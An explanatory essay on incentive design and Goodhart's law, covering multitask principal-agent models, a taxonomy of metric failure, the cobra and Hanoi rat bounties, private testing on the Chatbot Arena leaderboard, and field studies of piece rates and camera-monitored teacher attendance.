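In the second form, f and g are arrows drawn from the same point, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for units. If the clerk counted paws instead of rabbits, g would be four times as long and the best rate a quarter as high, and nothing else would change. The angle measures alignment, and its cosine is 1 when the metric weights the tasks in the same proportions as the goal, 0 when the arrows are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

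In the example of the bounty on dead rabbits, suppose that each unit of trapping brings in two wild rabbits, each worth £1 in saved crops. Each unit of breeding produces one rabbit to hand in and saves no crops. Then f = (2, 0), g = (2, 1), and the best bounty is 4/5, or 80p.

| Bounty per rabbit | Trapping effort | Breeding effort | Crops saved | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
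| £0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | £1.60 | £0.40 | £1.20 |
| £0.80 | 1.6 | 0.8 | £3.20 | £1.60 | £1.60 |
| £1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 | £4.00 | £2.50 | £1.50 |
| £1.60 | 3.2 | 1.6 | £6.40 | £6.40 | £0.00 |

The best possible outcome is two units of trapping and no breeding, for a surplus of £2. No bounty can achieve this, because the clerk cannot pay for wild rabbits without also paying for bred ones. A bounty of £1, the true value of a wild rabbit, leads the resident to do two units of trapping, but also to spend 50p worth of effort on breeding. Lowering the bounty slightly reduces this wasted effort and loses almost no value from trapping, because the last bit of trapping was barely worth the effort. The best bounty is therefore below £1.

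For any f and g with a positive b*, doubling the best rate reduces the surplus to zero. The regulator can get at most a fraction cos²θ of the best conceivable surplus, or 80% here.

These figures add the council's and the resident's gains together, which is reasonable if the council can charge a fixed fee for the right to claim bounties. Few bounties have such a fee. Without one, a council that cares only about its own gain should offer 40p, half the efficient rate. It then gets £1.60 of crops for 80p in bounties. If the resident also dislikes risk and luck affects the number of rabbits, rσ² is added to the denominator of b*, which lowers the rate further.

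Some metrics are so badly aligned that no reward is worth offering. Suppose that a trapped rabbit is usually a doe about to have a litter, so one unit of trapping brings in one rabbit and saves £2 of crops. Suppose also that breeding has become efficient, so each unit produces three rabbits, but enough escape to do £1 of damage. Now f = (2, −1) and g = (1, 3). With a bounty of £1, the resident does one unit of trapping and three of breeding. The trapping saves £2 of crops, the escaped rabbits eat £3 worth, and the effort costs £5, so the surplus is −£6. A smaller bounty does less damage, but every positive bounty does some. The formula gives a bounty of −£0.10, which is a small charge for handing in rabbits. Since residents can avoid the charge by not handing any in, the council should offer nothing, even though the trapping it wants does raise the metric.

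The American bank Wells Fargo had a similar experience. It rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, a business Holmström describes as highly profitable for a time. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it then paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation. Holmström treats opening fake accounts as the model's second task, which brought in bonuses but almost no profit. Counting the penalties, f2 was well below zero.

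In *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, Nuño-Ledesma (2025) tested the model in a laboratory with 88 students. The students played the agent, choosing two effort levels in each round, and a computer played the principal. The angle between metric and goal was 17.1° for half the students and 70.8° for the other half. Each student played 16 rounds at the best rate for their own angle and 16 at the best rate for the other angle. Under the formula, the best rate for 17.1° is nearly three times the best rate for 70.8°.

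Strong rewards on the badly aligned metric increased effort and reduced the principal's profit, as the theory predicts. Weak rewards on the well-aligned metric also reduced profit, but by less than predicted, because students kept working harder than their pay justified. In the formula, setting the rate too low reduces profit exactly as much as setting it too high by the same amount. The experiment suggests that setting it too low may reduce profit less, at least when the metric is well aligned. However, the students' effort was only a number they typed, and they had an on-screen calculator to work out what each choice would earn. The result is therefore good evidence about how people respond to known payoffs, but weaker evidence about real jobs.

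### Why correlation is a poor guide

A regulator looking for a metric will probably check past data to see which candidates rise and fall with the goal. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, the economist George Baker (2002) showed that this can mislead because a correlation mixes up two features of a metric, distortion and risk. Distortion is the misalignment just described, and risk is the influence of things the agent does not control.

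Gibbons illustrates the argument with a company that aims for a high share price and could pay a division manager based on the division's accounting earnings. Booms and recessions move both numbers, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager paid for earnings will therefore neglect the long run, even if the two numbers were closely correlated in the past.

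The reward for a metric should depend on whether the actions that raise the metric also serve the goal, and data from a period when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour may contain no information about that. Suppose that only task 1 serves the goal and that everyone's effort has been constant for years. A metric that responds only to task 2 but is subject to exactly the same luck as the goal will be perfectly correlated with the goal in the historical data, yet the best reward for it is zero. If another metric responds only to task 1 and is subject to luck unrelated to the goal's, its correlation with the goal will be zero, but a risk-neutral agent who is paid for it at the right rate will do exactly what the regulator wants.

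The two "tasks" can also be one action in different circumstances. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss an earlier model by Baker in which the agent learns something about the situation before acting. The resident, for example, may find out each morning whether the rabbits are in the wheat or out on the heath, where they do no harm. The council pays the same for rabbits from either place, so the resident will hunt hardest on the days when rabbits are easiest to catch, whether or not hunting helps on those days. Holmström and Milgrom note that the mathematics is the same as with two tasks, and so is the conclusion that the reward should be weaker.

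That conclusion can reverse when current results affect the agent's future. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, study agents who also care about their future careers, or who expect good results to bring harder targets. For these agents, a more distorted performance measure may call for stronger pay incentives.

### When the best reward is zero

In the two-task model, trapping more does not make breeding any harder for a resident. But tasks often compete for the same hours. Holmström and Milgrom's main example is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, and critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to spend the time on basic skills.

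Suppose the regulator can measure basic skills but not reasoning, and that teachers spend some time on reasoning anyway because they want to. Let B1 and B2 be the value of one more hour on basic skills and on reasoning. Let D be the time on reasoning that a teacher gives up for each extra hour on basic skills. If the test is exact, or the teacher does not mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to:

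b* = B1 − D × B2

If an hour spent on either basic skills or reasoning is worth £10, and an extra hour on basic skills takes 45 minutes from reasoning, the best reward is £10 − £7.50 = £2.50. If an hour of reasoning is worth £16 instead, the same calculation gives −£2. But if a school charged teachers for good scores, they could lower the scores without losing anything themselves, so the school should pay nothing, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, D is negative and the reward should be more than £10.

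D replaces the ratio C12/C22 in the original, where C12 is how much the marginal cost of one task rises as the agent does more of the other, and C22 is how much the marginal cost of reasoning rises as the agent does more reasoning. If the test is noisy and the teacher is risk-averse, we also divide by 1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22), which restores the correction for luck.

The case for a zero reward is strongest when the agent cares about the total hours worked but not how they are divided among tasks. Holmström and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's care or helpfulness, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. They assume that people are content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder will do that much and divide the time however the owner asks. Even a tiny bonus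 for speed gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

If the owner had even a poor measure of care, he could instead reward both tasks equally, so that the builder had no reason to favor one over the other. Holmström explains that both rewards would then have to be weak, because a strong reward on the poor measure would make the builder's pay depend too much on luck.

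Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which voids any deadline. Fast-food chains provide a better comparison because their restaurants are nearly identical. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a chain-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom argue that franchisees can have a strong incentive to sell because they also own the restaurant's long-term value, which a salaried manager with the same incentive would neglect. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chain paid its managers by sales.

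Experiments disagree about whether paying for quantity makes workers neglect quality. In a field experiment by Hong and colleagues (2018), a firm introduced pay for quantity, and inspectors checked quality without the workers knowing. Workers sacrificed quality for quantity, and the effect was much stronger among those whose base pay was a flat wage than among those already on piece rates. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Alubaydli, Andersen and colleagues call the earlier evidence mixed. They identify conditions under which piece rates produce both more output and better quality than a fixed wage, and their own laboratory and field experiments found cases of this. A regulator therefore has to check whether tasks compete in the particular job, and can't assume that a zero reward is safe.

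The right strength also depends on the agent's own motives. A weak reward for basic skills protects the teaching of reasoning only if teachers care enough about reasoning to teach it without a reward for it. If they care about it a great deal, even a strong reward for basic skills might do little harm. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, shows that a firm can use this by hiring managers who favour what it measures badly, so that it can strongly reward what it measures well.

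### How far the formulas depend on their assumptions

The formulas for the best bonus rate all assume that pay rises in a straight line with the metric. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that the best straight-line contract is not the best possible contract in the basic model. If luck follows a normal distribution, the regulator can pay a fixed wage and impose a severe penalty for an extremely bad result. A diligent agent almost never suffers the penalty and so bears almost no risk, but fear of it is enough to prevent slacking. This works because slacking makes an extremely bad result many times more likely.

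Such a scheme depends on the agent choosing an effort level once and sticking to it. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a monthly target do better to push further sales into the next month once they have reached the target or have no hope of reaching it. Gibbons describes how division managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce a steady rise. With straight-line pay, each additional sale earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under fairly strong assumptions, straight-line pay is the best contract for an agent who can adjust effort along the way. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, reach a similar result for a risk-neutral agent who can gamble with the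 results and whose losses are limited. Straight-line pay is thus a reasonable assumption, but it only removes gaming of the pay scale, so residents paid a fixed bounty per rabbit can still breed rabbits to collect it.

The cosine formula depends more heavily on its assumption that every task is equally hard. Suppose that breeding rabbits in the 80p example becomes twelve times as easy, so that its marginal cost rises a twelfth as fast. The arrows f and g and the angle between them stay the same. But the resident now does twelve times as much breeding at any given bounty, so the best bounty falls to 25p and the surplus falls from £1.60 to 50p.

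Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, proved that the better aligned of two equally noisy metrics is guaranteed to be the better one to reward only if all tasks are equally difficult and working on one does not make another harder or easier. Otherwise, the best metric gives extra weight to the tasks that the agent finds easy.

Suppose the council hires a catcher who dislikes risk, and that trapping and mending fences are equally valuable, but the marginal cost of mending fences rises nine times as fast. The council pays according to a score and chooses how much weight each task gets. To make the comparison fair, every possible score has the same *signal-to-noise ratio*, |g|²/σ², and the catcher's risk aversion, r, equals this ratio. An aligned score would weight the tasks equally. In Schnedler's formula, the best score gives trapping five times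 the weight of fences, and with the best bonus rate for each score, it produces about 29% more surplus than the aligned one. This is because weight on fence-mending exposes the catcher to as much luck as weight on trapping, but produces much less extra work. If the catcher did not mind risk, the aligned score would be best.

To use this result, the council would have to know the effect of each task on its goal, f, and how hard the catcher finds each task, which Schnedler notes an agent has good reason to misreport. Mistakes about f do fairly little harm if they are not all in one direction. At any given bounty, the benefit is proportional to f and the cost of effort does not depend on f, so a council that is unsure of f can put its average estimate into the formula.

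Not knowing how the agent can game the metric is more dangerous. A council that has never heard of rabbit breeding believes that g = (2, 0), sets the bounty at £1, and expects a surplus of £2. If breeding is as hard as trapping, the surplus is £1.50. If breeding is twelve times as easy, the council loses £4. A council that knows about breeding but thinks both cases equally likely should offer about 38p. This is well below the midpoint between 80p and 25p, the best bounties for the two cases, because too high a bounty loses much more when breeding is easy.

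## How does an agent's response break the metric?

A council that has never heard of rabbit breeding may find in its records that the number of dead rabbits and the amount of crops saved rise and fall together. This correlation breaks once residents have a reason to raise the count. Breeding rabbits is only one way they can break it, so a rule against breeding may not stop them from exploiting the metric.

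In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four ways a metric can fail, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined more formally. Most of Garrabrant's 2017 examples use a person's height as a metric for basketball ability.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
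- Extremal: at extreme values of the metric, its usual relationship to the goal may no longer hold. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone acts on the system in a way that changes how the metric and the goal are related. Good players tend to be tall, but nobody grows taller by practising basketball.
- Adversarial: an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's causes the relationship to collapse. Players who want a place in the team may lie about their height.

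The regressional and extremal effects require only selection, which means picking from what already exists, while the causal effect requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention, which a school test can illustrate. A teacher may train pupils in general test-taking skills, which raises their scores on two different tests but weakens the correlation between those scores. The teacher may supply the answers, as the contractors in Texarkana did, which interferes with a step between what pupils know and what they score. Or the teacher may alter the marks.

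### When nobody offers a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial effect according to whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive. Without one, the agent pursues a goal that the regulator has overlooked or not worried about enough, and acts in the knowledge that the regulator will later select on the metric. They call this adversarial misalignment. Their model of it, which they name after Campbell's law, has two equations:

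M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The regulator's metric, M_R, is its goal, G_R, plus an error, X. The agent's goal is G_A. Before the regulator chooses, the agent filters the options by its own metric, M_A, which it designs with M_R in mind.

For example, suppose the council hires its rabbit catcher by interview, and a clerk who wants a friend to get the job draws up a shortlist of two. Some people interview better than they work (X = +1) and others work better than they interview (X = −1). For the clerk, G_A is +1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger. The product G_A × X is positive for friends who interview better than they work and for strangers who work better than they interview, so the clerk shortlists one of each. The list looks fair because half the people on it are strangers. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with being the clerk's friend among all applicants. But the council picks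 whoever interviews better, which is usually the friend.

If true ability follows a standard normal distribution, the friend gets the job about 92% of the time. The person hired is on average 0.21 standard deviations better than a typical applicant, compared with 0.39 if the clerk had picked the two names at random. The clerk has made the interview less useful to the council without changing anyone's score.

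The name of this model is a little misleading, because Manheim and Garrabrant would classify Campbell's own example as a cobra effect. The contractors he described in Texarkana were paid for test scores, so they had an incentive.

### Two kinds of cobra effect

In a cobra effect, the regulator uses an incentive to add its metric to the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds by what the agent does next.

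In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the regulator either could not observe this cause or had only ever seen it stay constant. For example, before the rabbit bounty, the number of rabbits bred in hutches to hand in at the town hall was always zero, so no analysis of past records could have revealed that it mattered.

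In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent selects more strongly for high values of the metric without changing what causes them. Suppose the council pays a trap-maker according to a trap's score in a one-day trial. The score is the trap's quality plus luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The trap-maker tests a number of traps in private and submits the one with the best score. The table gives the average results.

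| Traps tried | Best score | True quality of that trap | Best score if all traps are identical | True quality of that trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0 |

When the traps differ in quality, quality and luck vary equally, so each accounts for half of the winning score. The council gets a better trap when the trap-maker tries more of them, but not one as good as the score suggests. When the traps are identical, the winner is just the one tested on the luckiest day, and the council pays for an improvement it does not get.

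A council that understood this could halve every score. For traps that differ, the halved scores would be right on average, however many traps the trap-maker had tried. But if the trap-maker had made 100 copies of one design, halving a score of 3.5 would give an estimated quality of 1.75, when the average quality behind such a score is only about 0.85. To correct for this, the council would need to know the number of trials, which the trap-maker has no reason to reveal.

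### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Developers of AI chatbots have been able to do much the same on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The reward is the publicity that a high rank brings, since the site pays nothing for a high score.

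In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 developers and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately, then published the score of only one. To find out who owned the private versions, they asked each model who had trained it. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, in second place.

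The dispute that followed was largely about how many points a developer can gain this way. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to a claimed gain of more than 100 points and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Much of the disagreement arises because LMArena's figure is for identical versions, while the simulation uses versions that differ; the table above shows both cases.

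One can calculate both cases from the formulas in Singh and colleagues' paper. After 3,000 votes, luck has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical versions will therefore score about 14 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in true score, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points are a real difference and four are luck. (The paper's own approximations, which run high for 50 versions, give 18 and 56.)

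LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises the simulation for mixing these two things, arguing that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. This criticism is fair for the 43 points, as long as a higher true score on the Arena means a better model.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. A single pair of copies is weak evidence of the average gain, however. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since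 LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on it.

LMArena said any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and it publishes scores only for models the public can use. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply avoided the question of cherry-picking. Limiting publication to public models does not prevent cherry-picking, because a developer can release whichever version scored highest.

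LMArena's better defence is that it keeps collecting votes. The luck in new votes on a released model is independent of the luck in the earlier test, so the part of the score that came from a lucky test disappears over time. Garrabrant had recommended a similar method, choosing by one proxy and then estimating the true value with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first. The site, now called Arena, adopted a version of this. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* rules, dated April 2026, still let developers test several versions privately, but the score of a model tested this way remains "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release.

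New votes cannot correct a difference between what voters like and what makes a model useful. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. On 500 questions drawn from the Arena, with another AI model as judge, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that the 500-question test differs from the Arena because no humans vote on it. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of what a developer could gain on the leaderboard.

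Meta seems to have gone beyond selection. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Customising a model to please voters changes a cause of the score, so it is closer to a normal cobra effect. New voters would presumably like the customised model as much as the earlier ones did.

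### When selecting harder does harm

In the trap example, as long as the traps differed in quality, the council did better on average when the trap-maker tried more of them. This depends on luck following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens when large errors are more common. They keep only the options that score highest on the metric, then check whether the metric and the goal are still correlated among them. They call it the weak Goodhart's law when the correlation is about zero, so selecting harder is useless, and the strong Goodhart's law when the correlation is negative, so selecting harder does harm.

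The result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the quality of a trap lies between 0 and 1, and the council looks only at traps scoring above 10. The worst possible trap needs an error of more than 10 to qualify, and the best possible trap needs an error of more than 9. The tail matters because it determines how far an error that is large enough tends to exceed the minimum.

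If errors follow an exponential distribution, those above a minimum exceed it by the same amount on average, whatever the minimum is. The worst and best traps that pass the threshold then have the same average score, so a higher score among them is not evidence of higher quality. Raising the threshold therefore neither improves nor reduces the average quality of the traps selected.

If errors follow a power law, huge errors are much more common, and the average amount by which errors exceed a minimum grows with that minimum. For instance, if the probability density of an error falls with the fourth power of its size, errors above 10 average 15 and errors above 9 average 13.5. If a trap's score is its quality plus its error and the threshold is 10, the worst traps, with quality 0, need an error above 10 to pass, and those that do score 15 on average. The best traps, with quality 1, need an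 error above 9 and average 14.5, so a higher score above the threshold is now a sign of a worse trap.

In this case, as the council becomes more selective, the expected quality of the traps it chooses first rises and then falls back to the average for all traps. Extreme selection is therefore worse than moderate selection, but no worse than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, the limit is roughly the top half of options. With a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 14%, and safely taking only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation implies that the metric remains a reasonable guide until one selects about one option in 50 billion.

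These limits assume that the goal has no heavy tail. If quality has a heavier tail than error, the highest scores mostly belong to traps that are exceptionally good, and the metric becomes a better guide as the council selects more strictly.

The worst case arises when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where the error has the heaviest tails where the goal is worst. Selecting harder on the metric then makes the goal worse without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how quickly users become hooked on what it recommends. Across 100,000 possible settings of the system, the designers' metric correlates with user satisfaction at 0.8. But the setting that scores highest on the metric achieves a satisfaction of only 986, while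 the best setting achieves 56,539.

An agent that games a metric is likely to create this kind of dependence, because a resident who spends the day breeding rabbits has less time to trap them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normal, it makes little difference. For a high threshold m on the metric, the expected value of the goal above the threshold is approximately:

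E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. If a = b and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as it was for the traps. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive for any possible c, so the goal keeps rising with the metric.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the metric within the selected group shrinks to zero. They also redefine the older terms, so that an effect is weak if the goal stays below its maximum and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law traps were an example of the strong law under the 2024 definitions but would be an example of the weak law under the 2025 ones, because their quality falls to the average and not to zero.

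Their other case gives a less expected result. The goal is never negative, and low values of it go with large errors. Above a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is approximately:

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η / m)^(b − 1)

In this formula η is the smallest possible error and b is now the exponent of the tail, so a higher b means a lighter tail. At a threshold ten times η, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.001 if b = 4. The lighter tail does more damage, which is the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. This single constructed example does not imply that light tails are generally worse, but it does mean that a regulator cannot judge the danger from the tail of the error alone. The regulator would also have to know how the error and the goal are connected, and it has no direct way to find out if it cannot observe its goal.

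### Did anyone breed cobras?

In the usual story, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, then released them when the bounty ended. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a report by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, compares this story with newspapers and government records from the time.

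In 1872 the government of Madras offered two annas for every poisonous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March of that year and 425,057 in March 1873, and the government paid out £15,728 over the year. In May 1873 it limited the reward to cobras and halved it. A newspaper that reported the change mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money. It added that there seemed to be no limit to the number of wild snakes people could catch.

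In 1877 the government of Bombay decided against higher rewards for snakes because they would "put a premium on breeding", but it cited no case of anyone breeding them. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice. The society's secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that cobras had never, as far as he knew, bred in captivity. He thought the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward for any poisonous young. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to grow.

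The Friends of Snakes Society found no record from the period of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It traces the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. A lack of records does not prove that nobody bred snakes, and the society wants people to stop using the term, which it considers a colonial slur. It also gives Fayrer's opinion too much weight. Fayrer wanted more bounties, which gave him a reason to dismiss an objection to them, yet the society argues that his support for bounties makes him more credible. The naturalists' reply is better evidence, and it makes large-scale breeding unlikely. The records do show that the fear of gaming helped to keep rewards low.

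The rat bounty in Hanoi is better documented. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* is based on an interview with Michael Vann, a historian who first published on the episode in 2003. Rats multiplied in the sewers that the city's French rulers had built, and bubonic plague broke out. The French first hired teams of Vietnamese rat-catchers, who killed 20,114 rats on their best day, 12 June. This was not enough, so the French offered the public one cent per rat. They asked for only the tail because officials did not want to deal with thousands of corpses.

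People handed in record numbers of tails, but the plague did not noticeably decline. Officials then began to see live rats without tails, because people were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed more. Farmers outside the city were also breeding rats for the bounty. Both are normal cobra effects, but the first was possible only because the French had switched to a metric that no longer required a dead rat.

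Vann worked mainly from French records because Vietnamese accounts are hard to find. Vann says the French were furious because their spending was increasing the number of rats. This was not based on a count of the city's rats, so the bounty may have made things worse or merely wasted money. Saigoneer also repeats the cobra story as fact and sets it in Delhi, but the allegations that Friends of Snakes Society found concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal.

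### Where the categories overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the four effects often occur together. One reason is that regressional, extremal and causal describe how the relationship between metric and goal breaks down, while adversarial describes who is responsible. An agent can bring about any of the first three, so every cobra effect belongs to at least two categories. For example, breeding rabbits is both causal and adversarial, and submitting the luckiest of 100 traps is both regressional and adversarial.

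The same failure can also be classified in different ways. If a teacher alters marks, Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as causal if the teacher is the regulator, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent working for someone else, even though the marks are equally useless in both cases. Private testing on Chatbot Arena is a cobra effect if publicity counts as an incentive, and adversarial misalignment if it doesn't.

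The regressional category covers cases that call for opposite responses. Garrabrant calls it the most benign of the four and advises choosing the option with the highest metric anyway. This is right for normal errors, though it is doubtful that they even produce a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. Their definition requires the statistical relationship to collapse, but the best trap's quality was half its score at every level of selection. Their description of the regressional effect, in which the metric is the goal plus noise, also applies to power-law errors, for which choosing the highest metric is a mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results therefore don't match the taxonomy's divisions, since the harm in their power-law example doesn't need a change of regime, an intervention or an adversary.

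The taxonomy also leaves out the size of the effect, although Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. In the two-task model, residents bred rabbits both at the best bounty and at twice that bounty. The taxonomy puts both cases in the same category, even though doubling the bounty wiped out the entire gain.

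## How often do incentives work in practice, and how often do they backfire?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often incentives backfire. Researchers have instead studied particular schemes, some in large randomised trials and a few with a serious search for gaming. In the best-documented successes, people did much more of what the regulator wanted. In most of the failures, the metric rose by more than the goal did, or nothing much happened. Strictly, an incentive backfires only when the regulator would have done better to offer no reward, and clear cases of that are harder to find.

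### Paying for windows and for attendance

Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to piece rates averaging about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) analysed 19 months of company records covering 3,707 installers.

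After allowing for the month and year, output per worker was 36% higher under piece rates, and the same worker installed 20% more windows than before. (Both figures are log differences, equivalent to about 43% and 22% in ordinary percentages.) Much of the remaining gain came from changes in the workforce, because the most productive installers became less likely to leave under piece rates. A given worker's pay rose by 9.6%, so workers and the company each got about half of the gain from extra effort.

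Safelite switched areas with lower wages first rather than choosing at random, and its new managers had already made other changes. Comparing each worker's output before and after the switch, while allowing for company-wide changes from month to month, removes much of the resulting bias. Lazear also argues that the effect was not just a response to novelty, since the gain grew from 29% at first to 55% after a year. But that estimate does not follow the same individuals, so some of the growth may come from slower workers leaving.

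The easiest way to game a piece rate is to rush. At Safelite, however, a badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon, and the company could tell who had fitted it. That installer had to replace it unpaid and pay for the glass before getting any more paid jobs. Lazear's 1996 paper gives no defect figures, so the evidence that quality held up is indirect.

More than a dozen case studies, in trades from tree planting to shoe manufacturing, link performance pay to higher productivity. But the extra output can have a drawback that the employer does not see. Lazear cites a study of tree planters in British Columbia who planted more under piece rates but tired faster.

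Teaching is much harder to count than windows, but a teacher's attendance is easy to check. Seva Mandir, a charity that runs small village schools in Rajasthan, India, employs one teacher per school, so the school closes when the teacher is absent. The charity told teachers to work at least 20 days a month, scolded those who were often absent, and threatened to dismiss them. In August 2003, visitors still found 44% of the teachers absent.

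Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (*Incentives Work*, 2011) tested an incentive in 57 of these schools, chosen at random, and used 56 others for comparison. In the incentive schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera whose clock the teacher could not easily change. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

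The researchers measured absence by sending their own staff to every school once a month without warning, rather than relying on the photographs. They told teachers that the charity would not see what the staff recorded. Over 30 months, teachers were absent on 21% of visits to the camera schools and 42% of visits to the others.

These visits also show how much teachers gamed the system. The researchers had both a visit and a photographic record for the same day on 1,337 occasions, and the two agreed 80% of the time. In 13% of cases the school was open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. In the other 7% the school was closed although the photographs qualified. Only 54 of these closed-school cases, or 4% of all 1,337, involved a teacher who had left between the two photographs. The rest came from visits after closing time or from missing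 records.

The cameras let the charity both watch teachers more closely and pay them differently, so either change might explain the result. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who had been ill and worked only five days by the 21st could no longer earn a bonus that month, though the camera was still recording. Teachers in this position became more likely to work as soon as a new month began, while those already earning the bonus showed no such jump. This is good evidence that the money mattered, unless teachers also thought that the charity judged their attendance month by month.

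When the visitors found a school open, teachers in the camera schools were as likely as those in the other schools to be in the classroom, using the blackboard and talking to pupils, so there was no sign that paying for attendance led teachers to turn up without teaching. Pupils in the camera schools got about 30% more days of instruction. After a year, they scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests that had no effect on their teachers' pay, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Four years after the scheme began, teacher attendance was still 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

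### Paying for test scores

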